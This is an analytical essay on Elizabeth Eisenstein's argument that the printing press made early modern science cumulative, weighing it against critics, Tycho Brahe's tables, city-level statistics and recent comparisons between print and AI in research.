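# The printing press and the Scientific Revolution as a precedent for AI in research

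## Eisenstein's argument that printing made science cumulative

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that the printing press made European science cumulative, meaning that each generation of scholars could keep, correct and add to what the last one had found. She reasoned that printing gave scholars living far apart nearly identical copies of texts, tables and diagrams, so one reader's correction could reach all the others. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) cite her because she makes a detailed historical case that a new information technology can speed up discovery.

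Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz, Germany, in about 1450. Before that, Europeans copied every book by hand, and Eisenstein calls the conditions of learning then scribal culture. The Scientific Revolution, the change in how Europeans studied nature, runs by convention from 1543, when Nicolaus Copernicus published a sun-centered system of astronomy, to 1687, when Isaac Newton published his laws of motion and gravitation. By 1543, Europeans had been using printing presses for about ninety years.

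Eisenstein first worked on the French Revolution and moved to printing after finding no book or sizeable article that surveyed its consequences. *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (Eisenstein, 1968) offered her first proposals as speculations, "possibly unfounded and certainly still shaky". *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (Eisenstein, 1979) developed them in two volumes. Both works are narrower than their titles suggest. They deal mainly with how written communication changed for people in Western Europe who could already read, above all the Latin-reading professional elite, and treat the spread of literacy to everyone else as a side issue.

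### What changed when presses replaced copyists

Eisenstein begins with dissemination, and first with the number of books printing could produce. By the figures in her 1968 article, a hard-working copyist finished two books in a little under a year, while an early printed edition usually ran to between 200 and 1,000 copies. At that rate, one copyist would need about 100 to 500 years to match an edition by hand. Printing also required labor, which narrows this gap but does not close it. Eisenstein also compares two centers of production. Some ten thousand copyists worked around Paris and Orléans in the fifteenth century, which at two books each makes about 20,000 books a year. In Venice, 268 printers produced two million volumes between 1481 and 1501, or about 100,000 a year. She took these numbers from earlier historians and called the comparison very rough.

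Printing produced more copies of each book, but Eisenstein cares more about how it let a single scholar collect different books that had been scattered across Europe. Scholars no longer had to travel from library to library to consult them. A scholar with twenty books starts checking them against each other, whereas one with a single precious manuscript tends to write commentaries on it. In her example, printers issued the maps of Ptolemy, the second-century astronomer and geographer, alongside medieval world maps that contradicted them, which encouraged readers to resolve the contradictions. Sailors' hand-drawn charts had long been more accurate than either, but few people had ever seen one.

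Standardization, meaning that many readers had nearly identical copies, made it possible to correct errors at a distance. If an author found a wrong number on page 40, line 12, of a printed book, he could print an errata slip with the right number, and every owner of that edition could use it because the error was in the same place in every copy. This would not have worked for manuscripts, because each copyist broke the pages differently and made his own mistakes, so a correction to one copy might match nothing in the next. Eisenstein observes that the Renaissance editor Erasmus could therefore issue errata, while Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin around the year 400, could not.

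Eisenstein grants that early editions were less uniform than modern ones, and that a misprint spread as widely as a correction. In 1631 the king's printers in London left "not" out of the commandment against adultery and paid a fine for it. But when every copy contains the same mistake, one reader can find it and report it to everybody. The same holds for pictures, maps and mathematical notation, which she thought mattered more than the wording of texts. It held less easily for tables of numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Early Modern Books* notes that these needed far more numerals than an ordinary page and unusually careful proofreading.

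While a scribe had to think about the evenness of his letters, a printer preparing copy had to read the whole text and mark it up for the typesetters. Printers also competed for buyers, so they had a motive to make books easy to use. This led to what Eisenstein calls reorganization: title pages, running heads, numbered pages, indexes and cross-references. An index entry or citation that gives a page number works only if the page is the same in every reader's copy, and scientists need working citations to check each other's claims. By 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gesner could publish a 1,300-page catalogue of some 12,000 works in Latin, Greek and Hebrew.

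Eisenstein gave data collection its own heading in her 1979 book, having treated it as part of editing in 1968. She argues that a printed reference work stays open to improvement. Someone publishes an atlas, a chronology or a set of planetary tables, others compare it with what they know, and the next compiler starts from the published work instead of hunting for fragments. She observes that the charting of the planets, the mapping of the earth, the dating of ancient events and the listing of books all went through an upheaval before 1600. In each field, scholars first reproduced what the ancient Greeks of Alexandria had achieved and then quickly surpassed it. One of her own examples shows that publication alone was not enough. Gerard Mercator published his map projection in 1569, but it remained little known until 1599, when an English mathematician, Edward Wright, printed the rules for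 constructing it.

Eisenstein ranks preservation as the most important feature of printing. She calls it fixity, meaning that a printed text survives in many copies and does not change with each copying. When texts were copied by hand, a table of numbers got worse the more people used it, because each new copy kept the old mistakes and added some, and handling wore out the originals. A table left unused in a chest could still be destroyed by damp, vermin or fire. In 1417 the Italian book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of Lucretius's poem on atoms, *De rerum natura*. That manuscript has since vanished, but a copy of it survived, precariously, until a printer issued the poem in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600, by which time no single fire could have destroyed the poem.

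Eisenstein's largest claim follows from this. She argues that fixity is "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning". In her view, slow progress is normal when records decay by default, and historians need to explain the exceptional periods when astronomers did advance, such as the six centuries from Aristotle to Ptolemy. Historians had instead wondered why some 1,800 years passed between the Greek astronomer Hipparchus and Copernicus. Under scribal culture, people also couldn't be sure that a discovery was new, since some lost manuscript might already contain it.

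Fixity is also the part of the theory Eisenstein was least sure of. In her 1979 preface, she admits to having wondered whether she should put views "still in flux" into so permanent a form. Her best-known critic, the historian Adrian Johns, targets fixity too. In *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, he writes that piracy made any printed book "difficult to trust".

### Old books and new theories

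Early printers mostly reprinted old books. The French historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin concluded from this in 1958 that printing did not speed up the adoption of new theories, noting that Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* did not get a second edition until 1566. Eisenstein bluntly states the case against her own argument in *The Book of Nature Transformed* (2013), the science chapter of her abridged edition. She writes that quacks used the press more than serious astronomers did, that many of those astronomers kept their work out of print, and that important treatises seldom sold well. She concedes that many authorities go further and hold that early printers set science back by printing so much outdated material.

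Eisenstein replies that the many old texts in print were the raw material for the new theories. Readers who had several ancient authorities rather than one found that the authorities disagreed and that each had already attacked some of the others, which made it easier to doubt them all. She also denies that the number of editions measures the reach of Copernicus's ideas. In 1551 the German astronomer Erasmus Reinhold published tables calculated from *De revolutionibus*, and many people who never opened the book used them.

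Decent evidence supports the part of Eisenstein's argument about raw material. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich (1975) lists what Copernicus had in print: planetary tables he bought and annotated as a student in Kraków, a volume of ready-made planetary positions, a digest of Ptolemy's astronomy that he paraphrased closely in *De revolutionibus*, and later the first full printed edition of Ptolemy. Gingerich calls printing "a powerful catalyst" for the changes of the age and thinks the printed edition of *De revolutionibus* saved Copernicus's ideas from oblivion.

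The part of Eisenstein's argument about contradictions is weaker. Copernicus did complain that rival ancient schemes failed to fit together. But Gingerich thinks Copernicus was drawn to the beauty of a system that fixes the relative sizes of all the orbits, and that nothing in astronomy itself prevented someone from defending such a system centuries earlier. If so, the conflicting ancient texts gave Copernicus material to work with and perhaps a reason to look for a new system, but they did not give him the system itself.

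Eisenstein also conceded that the presses reproduced nonsense as faithfully as knowledge, and she concluded that print brought "new forms of mystification" along with enlightenment. In 1463 the Florentine scholar Marsilio Ficino translated a collection of mystical writings that he and his contemporaries believed preserved the wisdom of an Egyptian sage, Hermes Trismegistus. The translation went through fifteen printed editions before 1500 and many more in the next century before a scholar showed that the collection was compiled in the third century AD. Printers set Egyptian hieroglyphs in type more than three hundred years before anyone could read them, and readers invented meanings for them. Printers also published a backlog of alchemy and magic along with craft manuals, and few buyers could tell which was which.

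This limits what the five features can explain. Fixity preserves false texts as well as true ones, and identical copies of a false text are still false. Comparison removes errors only if readers can check the books against something outside them, as astronomers could check theirs against the sky.

### The case of the astronomical tables

Astronomical tables are lists of numbers from which a user can work out where the planets will be on any date. Astrologers were the main customers. The most influential set in Europe, the Alfonsine Tables, was named after King Alfonso X of Castile and used Ptolemy's earth-centered astronomy. The user counted the time since the eve of Alfonso's coronation in 1252, worked out each planet's average motion over that time, and added or subtracted a series of corrections. According to the University of Cambridge's *Astronomical Tables*, many users could not tell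 whether to add or subtract. So other people did the arithmetic for them and published ephemerides, booklets that give the planets' positions day by day.

The Alfonsine Tables circulated in manuscript for generations before they were first printed in 1483. Reinhold's Prutenic (Prussian) Tables of 1551 offered a competing set based on Copernicus. For the first time, an ordinary student could own tables for both systems. Tycho Brahe, a young Danish nobleman whose family had sent him to Leipzig to study law, bought both. According to a University of St Andrews biography, he spent his savings on them and on two printed ephemerides, and studied astronomy in secret while his tutor slept.

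In 1563 Brahe watched Jupiter and Saturn draw together in the sky and found that neither set of tables had predicted the event correctly, though the Copernican one came closer. The following year, on May 1, 1564, he entered his first systematic check in a notebook. He was seventeen. An analysis of the notebooks in the journal Inference gives the figures, from which these errors come:

| Planet | Ephemeris based on the Prutenic Tables | Ephemeris based on the Alfonsine Tables |
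|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1° 8′ behind | 2° 40′ behind |
| Jupiter | 1° 30′ behind | 2° 10′ behind |
| Saturn | 2° 24′ behind | 0° 7′ behind |

The full moon is about half a degree wide, so most of these errors were large enough to see without fine instruments. The Copernican ephemeris did better for Mars and Jupiter, and the Ptolemaic one did better for Saturn and Venus. Brahe concluded that astronomy needed new observations, and he made producing them his life's main work, at an observatory on the Danish island of Hven. After his death, Johannes Kepler used the results to compile the Rudolphine Tables, published in 1627. The University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables* gives their predictions as generally around thirty times better than those of earlier and competing tables.

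Brahe takes up a good deal of the chapter on the Copernican Revolution in Eisenstein's 1979 book because his case shows how printing helped astronomers build on earlier work. He could compare two printed works, each the same for every buyer, and he noticed that they conflicted and that both were wrong. Sixty-odd years later, a much better work was in print, which others could correct in turn.

It is unclear how much of the improvement printing caused. Decades of printed tables, and a new theory that Copernicus wrote with the help of printed books, did little to reduce the worst errors in predicted planetary positions. Gingerich used a computer to calculate where the planets were in the sixteenth century, compared the results with the ephemerides then in use, and found that the errors reached about the same size before and after Copernicus. The older ephemerides were off by as much as 5° for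 Mars, and Kepler complained that the Copernican prediction for Mars was still off by nearly 5° in 1625. Gingerich also found that Johannes Stöffler, the leading ephemeris-maker of the early sixteenth century, was still using plain Ptolemaic theory as the Alfonsine Tables had transmitted it.

Brahe's notebooks complicate this a little. He recorded 148 comparisons of longitude, a planet's position along the sun's apparent yearly path through the stars, for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The Copernican figure was closer than the Ptolemaic one in 116 of them, or 78 percent. That is a real advantage, although many of the entries come from runs of neighboring nights and so are not 148 separate tests. For the sun, the Ptolemaic figure was usually closer. These counts also don't measure how large the worst errors were. On August 23, 1593, the Ptolemaic Alfonsine Tables placed Mars almost 5° too far ahead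 and the Copernican Prutenic Tables placed it more than 4½° too far behind, so the Copernican prediction was closer by 25 minutes of arc but still useless.

So the great gain in the accuracy of planetary tables came after Brahe had measured the sky afresh and Kepler had replaced the old circles with ellipses. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had already written that the data available to astronomers underwent no potentially revolutionary change until half a century after Copernicus's death. Eisenstein quotes this remark and disputes it, arguing that the data available to every reader of books were transformed during Copernicus's lifetime. Kuhn uses "data" to mean observations, while Eisenstein uses it to mean what a scholar could look up, and on the accuracy of planetary tables the evidence favors Kuhn. Brahe could learn from printed books that the tables were wrong, but he needed instruments,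 assistants and more than twenty years on an island to find the right numbers.

An astronomer with a manuscript of the Alfonsine Tables could have seen that Mars was not where the tables predicted, but Gingerich found almost no recorded observations from before 1450. Perhaps nobody was looking, or perhaps people looked and their notes were lost, as Eisenstein's account of scribal culture would suggest. We cannot tell which from the surviving record.

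Brahe finished a catalogue of 1,004 stars in 1598, and it circulated in manuscript for decades. *Three editions of the star catalogue of Tycho Brahe* (Verbunt and van Gent, 2010) traces its history. Some of the manuscript copies went to princes whose patronage Brahe wanted. A shorter version with 777 stars was printed in 1602, the year after he died, but the full catalogue was not printed until Kepler's edition of 1627. Most of the positions are accurate to a few minutes of arc. About 15 percent are off by more than ten minutes, probably because of errors in computing or copying, and copying errors are the kind of damage Eisenstein expects from scribes. Kepler had joined Brahe in Prague in 1600 and worked from the manuscript observations, so at the decisive step the data passed between two men who knew each other.

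Johns reads Brahe's career in nearly the opposite way to Eisenstein. Brahe had his own press running on Hven by 1584, and when paper ran short he built a paper mill as well. He did not run the press as a business. The University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe's Books* describes large print runs of which only a few copies left his hands in his lifetime, as gifts to princes, nobles and fellow scholars, some of them richly bound and colored by hand. According to The Austin Chronicle's review of *The Nature of the Book*, Johns argues that Brahe escaped the piracy and textual corruption that plagued other authors of the time by controlling the writing, printing and distribution of his books. If that is right, Brahe's books were reliable because he kept them out of the ordinary book trade, and their fixity owed more to his control over production on Hven than to the printing press itself.

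This argument is persuasive about the books Brahe made, but it doesn't address the ones he bought. The tables and ephemerides he started with were commercial products that a student could afford, and they were uniform enough for him to test two rival systems on one night. Even his own work did not stay private for long. In 1598 he printed fewer than a hundred copies of an illustrated book on his instruments. Hemenway (2009) describes a trade edition that was on sale by 1602, printed mostly from the same woodblocks and plates.

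## Whether printing caused the Scientific Revolution

Most historians who reject parts of Eisenstein's argument still think printing mattered to science. They disagree with her about how much the press itself made books reliable, and about whether print could have changed the study of nature without universities, patrons and a habit of sharing results. More recently, economists have tried to measure the effect of the press by comparing European cities.

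### Whether the press made books reliable

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Johns extends his reading of Brahe to the whole book trade. He argues that the piracy and corruption Brahe escaped were normal, and that people had to build the trust Eisenstein credits to print. The Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, kept a register of which member had the right to print each book. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, appointed its own printers and kept a register of who had reported each discovery first. Williams (2004), in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*, quotes Johns as crediting the preservation of texts to "printing put to use in particular ways" rather than to printing itself.

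One of Johns's main cases is the star catalogue of John Flamsteed, England's first Astronomer Royal. Flamsteed spent decades at Greenwich measuring the positions of stars and did not want to publish until he had finished. Newton, then president of the Royal Society, wanted the data sooner. In 1712 the astronomer Edmond Halley published an edition against Flamsteed's wishes, and Flamsteed complained that Halley had spoiled it with errors. Flamsteed later obtained and burned about 300 of the 400 copies. His own version appeared in 1725, after his death.

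An astronomer who owned both editions could not tell from the printing which one to believe. He needed to know something about the two men and their quarrel. This happened more than 250 years after Gutenberg, so the newness of printing cannot explain it. Eisenstein's idea of fixity also conflates whether a text survives with whether readers should trust it, and this case separates the two. The 1712 edition survived its own author's attempt to destroy it, as she would expect of a text in 400 copies, but Johns is right that the press could not help readers decide whether to trust it.

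Johns and Eisenstein argued the point in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Eisenstein (2002), in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, called Johns's book impressive and said that they agreed more than some reviewers thought. According to Williams, she mainly objected that he merged the fifteenth-century spread of printing shops with the industrialization of printing four centuries later. The timing matters for science because, if dependable print arrived only with industrial presses, it came too late to help Copernicus or Newton. Johns replied that he too counted the beginning of print culture among the most important episodes in Western history, and that he meant to supplement her book, not replace it.

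Anthony Grafton, the historian who introduced the exchange, had reviewed Eisenstein's book critically in 1980. He thought she exaggerated the failings of manuscripts and relied too heavily on other historians' work. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books had noticed the same reliance in 1979 but considered it inevitable in such a broad synthesis, and judged her thesis about science "at least probably true".

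Johns has shown that printed books were less dependable than Eisenstein implies. To overturn her argument about science, he would also need to show that they were no better than manuscripts for comparing and correcting results, which is much harder. Some evidence suggests that printed books were better for this. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) uses machine learning to study printed editions of a medieval astronomy textbook, the *Sphere* of Johannes de Sacrobosco. It finds that by the end of the sixteenth century students across Europe were learning the same astronomy, at least from the text of these books. Manuscripts of the *Sphere* rarely had more than five illustrations, while printed editions came to have 40 to 50.

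This uniformity arose partly because printers copied one another's editions, which made life hard for authors but helped standardize what students read. But the astronomy those students shared was mostly the old earth-centered kind, and it gave Copernicus no particular advantage.

The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass argues that Eisenstein's main thesis, that printing had revolutionary effects, is even stronger than she proposed. He thinks both sides pay too much attention to books. Gutenberg broke off work on his Bible in 1454–55 to print 2,000 indulgences, the certificates by which the Catholic Church granted remission of sins. In 1499–1500 a single printer produced 142,950 of them for the monastery of Montserrat in Spain. The certificates had blanks for a name and a date, so printing led people to write more by hand. Stallybrass makes a good case that print changed how churches and governments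 worked, but his evidence gives less support to the claim about science, because such forms didn't help anyone correct planetary tables.

### Whether print was enough without institutions and norms

Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, puts more weight on demand. She told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* (2026), that people's demand for books came before the press. After the Black Death of the 1340s, the Italian scholar Petrarch urged people to recover the books of ancient Rome so that they could raise better rulers. His followers searched for manuscripts and built libraries, and library building boomed from the 1410s. Inventors then looked for cheaper ways to make books. If she is right, some of the growth in learning that historians credit to printing began before the press and helped bring it about.

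The press also took decades to become profitable. A printer had to buy the paper for a whole edition before selling a single copy, and Mainz had few buyers. By Palmer's account, Gutenberg and his apprentices went bankrupt, and printers did not make money until the 1490s. By then they had set up in Venice, where a printer could give ten copies to each of thirty ships' captains bound for different cities. Later, printers also traded at book fairs, where one who arrived with a thousand copies of one book could go home with five copies each of two hundred different books.

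A working book trade was not enough to make investigators publish. Printers had been at work for more than sixty years when Leonardo da Vinci died in 1519, but he left his findings in notebooks. Palmer thinks he used mirror writing to keep them secret, although a left-handed man might also find it convenient. The habit of secrecy was older than print. Filippo Brunelleschi, who built the dome of Florence's cathedral, burned his plans so that nobody could repeat the feat. Palmer credits the English philosopher Francis Bacon with changing this habit. Bacon argued after 1600 that investigators should share their observations, and he called this the greatest act of charity because it would help everyone who lived afterward.

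Palmer's dates are a little too neat. In 1543, Copernicus published *De revolutionibus* and Andreas Vesalius published his illustrated book on human anatomy. Bacon was not born until 1561, so some scholars clearly wanted to publish before anyone told them it was a duty. Still, Eisenstein concedes that for a century and a half many astronomers chose not to share their findings, even though the press gave them the means to do so.

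The economic historian Joel Mokyr credits both the press and these norms. He counts printing among the most important inventions for making knowledge easier to access. *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar, 2019) finds that a book often cost a year's wages in 1460, and less than a day's by the mid-1500s. But lower prices alone gave scholars no reason to write, and Mokyr points out in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth* that people who take up an idea rarely pay the person who had it. Scholars worked largely for reputation, which could bring them a university post or a patron. Galileo, for example, left his professorship at Padua to become court mathematician to the rulers of Florence. Mokyr also stresses that Europe had many competing states, so no single ruler could suppress an idea everywhere.

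Scholars built their reputations within the Republic of Letters, a European network whose members exchanged findings through mostly handwritten letters and later also through journals. According to Shuttleworth and Charnley (2016), in *Science periodicals in the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries*, publishing results in a journal started to become routine only in the early nineteenth century. Until then, a personal letter or a lecture was just as acceptable. Scholars therefore still sent each other much of their news in manuscript throughout the Scientific Revolution. Print made their correspondence easier, since two scholars who owned the same edition could argue about the same page.

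Accounts of this kind tend to become lists of causes. In *On the Birth of Science as We Know It*, the economic historian DeLong (2026) names five forces that reinforced one another: competition among divided elites, a craft tradition of making instruments, a religious climate that often favored inquiry, networks built on print, and institutions that made it easier to reach stable beliefs. All five are plausible, but historians need a comparison to determine what would have happened without any one of them.

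### Printing in China and Korea

Printing on its own was not enough to start a scientific revolution, since China and Korea were printing books long before Gutenberg and had nothing like one. Chinese printers were producing books on a large scale by the tenth century, using carved wooden blocks, and a Chinese inventor made movable type in about 1040. Some Chinese printed books dealt with science and mathematics. Koreans were printing with metal type by about 1230, two centuries before Gutenberg.

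The reviewer in The New York Review of Books tried to defend Eisenstein against this objection. He argued that carving blocks was slow and expensive, and that movable type saved little work in a script with thousands of characters, while Europeans needed only a few dozen letters. On this view, China never had the kind of printing Eisenstein describes because it lacked an alphabet.

This argument is ingenious but not very convincing. A set of carved blocks gives readers identical pages and pictures, and a printer can store the blocks and reuse them years later, so woodblock printing also provides fixity. Chinese books could also be cheap. Matteo Ricci, an Italian Jesuit who lived in China from 1582 until his death in 1610, was struck by how many there were and how little they cost. Korea is also a problem for the theory, because King Sejong introduced a Korean alphabet in the 1440s, when the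 country already had metal type. It is not a clean test, though, since scholars and officials there went on writing mainly in Chinese.

A better explanation may be that what a society does with a press depends heavily on what its readers already want. The Chinese state regulated printing, which largely served the educated officials who ran the government. European printers also followed their customers, who wanted many religious books. Hugh-Jones and Tvede (2022), in *Technology of cultural transmission I*, point out that theories of printing as a carrier of technical knowledge cannot explain why so many early printed books were religious.

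The comparison doesn't refute Eisenstein, who said only that printing belonged "among the causes" of modern science and disliked single-cause explanations. It also cannot show whether printing was necessary, because the only Scientific Revolution happened in a region full of printing presses.

### What the statistics on cities can show

Europe offers more cases to compare, because some cities had a press decades before others. Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) covers more than 1,000 historic cities, about 200 of which had a press by 1500. It finds that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities.

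Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2019), in *How the medium shapes the message*, apply this approach to science. They counted how many people with biographies in at least 15 language editions of Wikipedia were born in each of 5,335 European cities. A simple comparison would mislead, because a rich city might attract printers and also raise scientists, without either causing the other. They therefore used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, a factor assumed to affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. Printers spread out from Mainz, so nearer cities tended to get presses earlier, and they argue that distance did not otherwise affect who was born where.

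They first used distance to predict whether a city had a press by 1500, then tested whether the predicted presses, rather than the actual ones, were associated with more births of famous people. The table below compares these estimates with the simple correlations and gives standard errors in parentheses. The last two rows come from the 2017 preprint by Jara-Figueroa and colleagues.

| People born in the city | Simple correlation with having a press | Estimate using distance to Mainz |
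|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 0.089 (0.004) | 0.222 (0.043) |
| Artists | 0.202 (0.007) | 0.302 (0.067) |
| Political leaders | 0.188 (0.009) | 0.130 (0.081) |
| Writers and other humanities figures | 0.103 (0.006) | 0.058 (0.050) |
| Religious figures | 0.067 (0.005) | 0.057 (0.042) |

The effects for scientists and artists are statistically significant, and the other three are not. The effect of 0.222 for scientists is on a logarithmic scale, but it cannot be read as about 25 percent more scientists. Most of these cities produced no famous scientist, and zero has no logarithm, so the authors must have adjusted the counts first, though they don't explain how. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) proves that effects on such adjusted scales cannot be read as percentages, because a rise from zero to one has no percentage equivalent. If the authors added one to each count and took the natural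 logarithm, which is a common choice, then going from no scientists to one adds 0.69. An effect of 0.222 would then mean roughly one more famous scientist for every three cities with a press.

The period is unclear too. In the study's text, the range of birth years is 1450 to 1550, but in the caption of the results table it is 1400 to 1550. The preprint has the same inconsistency. Someone born in 1400 was already fifty when Gutenberg began printing, so the choice could matter. Either range includes Copernicus and Brahe but leaves out Galileo, Kepler and Newton, who were all born after 1550, so the study covers only the beginning of the Scientific Revolution. It also credits scientists to their birthplaces, though many worked elsewhere.

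The contrast with political leaders is weaker than it looks. The 95 percent range is about 0.14 to 0.31 for scientists and about −0.03 to 0.29 for political leaders. These ranges overlap so much that the effect could be the same for both groups.

A more basic worry is that distance from Mainz may affect science in ways unrelated to printing. Mainz lies on the Rhine, one of Europe's main trade routes. If nearby cities did well after 1450 for other reasons, the method would overstate the effect of the press. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues answer that distance from Mainz did not predict where famous scientists and artists were born before printing. That is a sensible check, but it cannot detect anything that changed after 1450, and it relies on few early scientists. The instrument should also make the estimate smaller by removing the head start of rich cities, but the estimate for scientists more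 than doubled. In a separate analysis of 73 cities that had presses, each year's delay in getting the first press went with a delay of almost thirteen years in the birth of the first famous scientist, which is hard to attribute to the press alone.

Printing may also have changed who was remembered more than who made discoveries. People who had published printed books were easier for later generations to find, including Wikipedia's editors. *Flaminio Rota* describes a sixteenth-century anatomist who was famous in his day without any scientific publications, and people like him could easily drop out of the record. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge this problem, concluding that new media can bias historical records toward whatever suits the medium. They also find that countries with more televisions had more famous athletes, presumably because television made athletes better known rather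 than better at their sports.

The estimated effect of printing on the number of famous writers and philosophers is about a quarter of the effect for scientists and is not statistically significant. If printing mainly kept authors' names alive, writers and philosophers should have gained at least as much as scientists did. Fame therefore probably does not explain the whole effect for scientists, but a count of famous people cannot show how much of it came from discovery.

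Dittmar avoids the problem of fame by using university payrolls, which recorded what professors earned at the time. He collected 8,357 yearly salaries from seven Italian universities, including Bologna and Padua. Before printing, the median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker, and afterward about twice as much. Professors of scientific subjects such as astronomy and anatomy got larger raises than professors of law or theology, and their pay rose further when they published scientific work. The share of scientific courses, which had been flat or falling, began to rise once printing had spread. These changes all started before the Reformation.

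The payrolls also help answer Palmer's point that demand for books came before the press. Pay for professors of the classical subjects that Petrarch's followers valued was already growing before printing, and the trend turned toward science only afterward. Demand for ancient books may well have led to the press, but it does not explain the turn toward science.

Dittmar finds that scientific activity grew most where presses arrived in places with universities and competing rulers. Both had existed for centuries but had given science limited support. He also finds that the effect on science was concentrated in cities that would have acquired a press in the 1400s regardless of their location. This is a serious problem for the study of 5,335 cities, because an instrument based on distance measures the effect only in places where distance determined whether a press arrived.

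Dittmar provides the most persuasive statistical evidence that printing helped science, and it supports Mokyr's view that the press and Europe's institutions worked together. The evidence comes from a preliminary paper, though, and measures what universities paid for and taught rather than new discoveries. Much of the natural philosophy they taught in 1500 was still Aristotle's.

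## How writers on AI use the printing press

Writers compared computers with the printing press long before they applied the comparison to AI. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998), James Dewar, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, argued that the press was the first true one-to-many medium, that networked computers were the first many-to-many medium, and that no other change in communications compared with these two. He listed the Scientific Revolution among the changes that historians connect with print. Because print had profound effects on its age, he expected networks to have similarly profound effects, though he called this "speculation of the highest order" and admitted that the history was disputed.

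Dewar expected the internet's most important effects to be unintended, as the move to a sun-centered universe had been. He also expected them to take decades, because the important effects of print were not clear for more than a hundred years. He therefore concluded that governments should leave the internet unregulated, since societies that regulated the press had suffered for it. That last step is weak, because England still required printers to get a license for each book in 1687, when Newton published his laws of motion there. Dewar and Ang later applied Eisenstein's work directly to internet policy in *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, while granting that its main value was for understanding early modern Europe.

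### Print as evidence that AI can speed up discovery

*How artificial intelligence can revolutionise science* (The Economist, September 2023) argued that AI could speed up science because new tools had done so before. The magazine thought this promise had "a stronger historical basis" than the failed predictions that the telegraph would bring world peace and the internet would end nationalism. In the seventeenth century, microscopes and telescopes encouraged researchers to trust their own observations over ancient authorities, and journals gave them a new way to share results. From the late nineteenth century, research laboratories brought people, ideas and materials together on an industrial scale, which led to artificial fertilizer and the transistor.

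The Economist argued that journals and laboratories did more for science than instruments did because they changed how scientists worked. It thought AI could do the same through software that searches the published literature for connections researchers have missed, and through robotic laboratories that form hypotheses and test them in hundreds or thousands of experiments.

Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who spent 37 years at IBM, added the printing press to this argument when he summarized the magazine's coverage on his blog. He wrote that Gutenberg's press had made the scientific advances of the period possible, and that large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, could likewise help people derive new knowledge from old.

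The difference matters because journals came much later than presses. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, when Galileo and Kepler were already dead. The Economist lists the pendulum clock among the results of this period, but Christiaan Huygens built the first one in 1656. Journals may have contributed to the last decades of the Scientific Revolution, but they came too late to start it. The magazine's claim about telescopes is stronger, because Galileo was using them by 1609.

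Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, also prefers the telescope as a comparison. The Economist's *How scientists are using artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that AI could bring "a new renaissance of discovery". A telescope shows its user things that are in no book, so his comparison fits best with a history in which new observations drove the change. Eisenstein instead emphasized what scholars could look up in books once presses had multiplied existing texts.

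The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, discussed a version much closer to Eisenstein's in the interview *Patrick Collison — Why Silicon Valley's most talented should leave*. Collison credited the idea to the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour. Patel set it out again in June 2026, with Aristotle as the example.

In Collison's version, printing made knowledge more rigid, and therefore easier to disprove. If a scholar has one handwritten copy of Aristotle and finds a claim in it that contradicts another passage, or something he has seen himself, he can always assume the scribe made a mistake. If scholars in many cities own the same printed edition, they all find the same claim on the same page. None of them can blame an error in his own copy, so they have to consider that Aristotle was wrong.

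This is the standardization that Eisenstein described, but she stressed that identical copies help readers correct a book, whereas Latour argues that they help readers refute it. His argument has a gap when the example is Aristotle. Printers set Aristotle's works from manuscripts, so a loyal reader could still blame an error on a scribe who had died centuries earlier. The argument works better for a new book such as Reinhold's tables, which had not been through centuries of copying. If those tables put Mars in the wrong place, the fault lay with Reinhold, his printer or Copernicus, and other astronomers could work out which.

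In the same interview, Patel extended the argument to AI, suggesting that companies that write a lot down would be the first to become more productive with it, because elsewhere a model lacks the context it needs. Collison thought this was probably true, but added that a good enough model might pick things up quickly anyway. The prediction is sensible, but it requires only enough text for a model to use, whereas the argument about Aristotle depends on many readers finding the same error in a shared text. Patel's prediction gives no particular reason to expect faster scientific discovery.

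Patel now expects very fast progress, but his reasons have little to do with the printing press. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. The printing precedent would suggest a slower pace, measured in decades.

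### AI as a cultural technology

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues argue in *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) that people should treat large language models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries. They argue that it is a mistake to treat a model as an individual agent and debate how intelligent it is. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who later worked with Gopnik on this idea, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another (Shalizi, 2025). This definition excludes steam power, even though steam power also changed culture.

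The theory behind this view separates passing knowledge on from discovering it. People pass knowledge on by imitation, which can copy a false belief perfectly. To discover something new, they have to test their ideas against the world and revise them. Progress needs both, because imitation would be useless if nobody had anything new to imitate. If language models are like print in this respect, they can spread and recombine what people have discovered, but people still have to make the discoveries.

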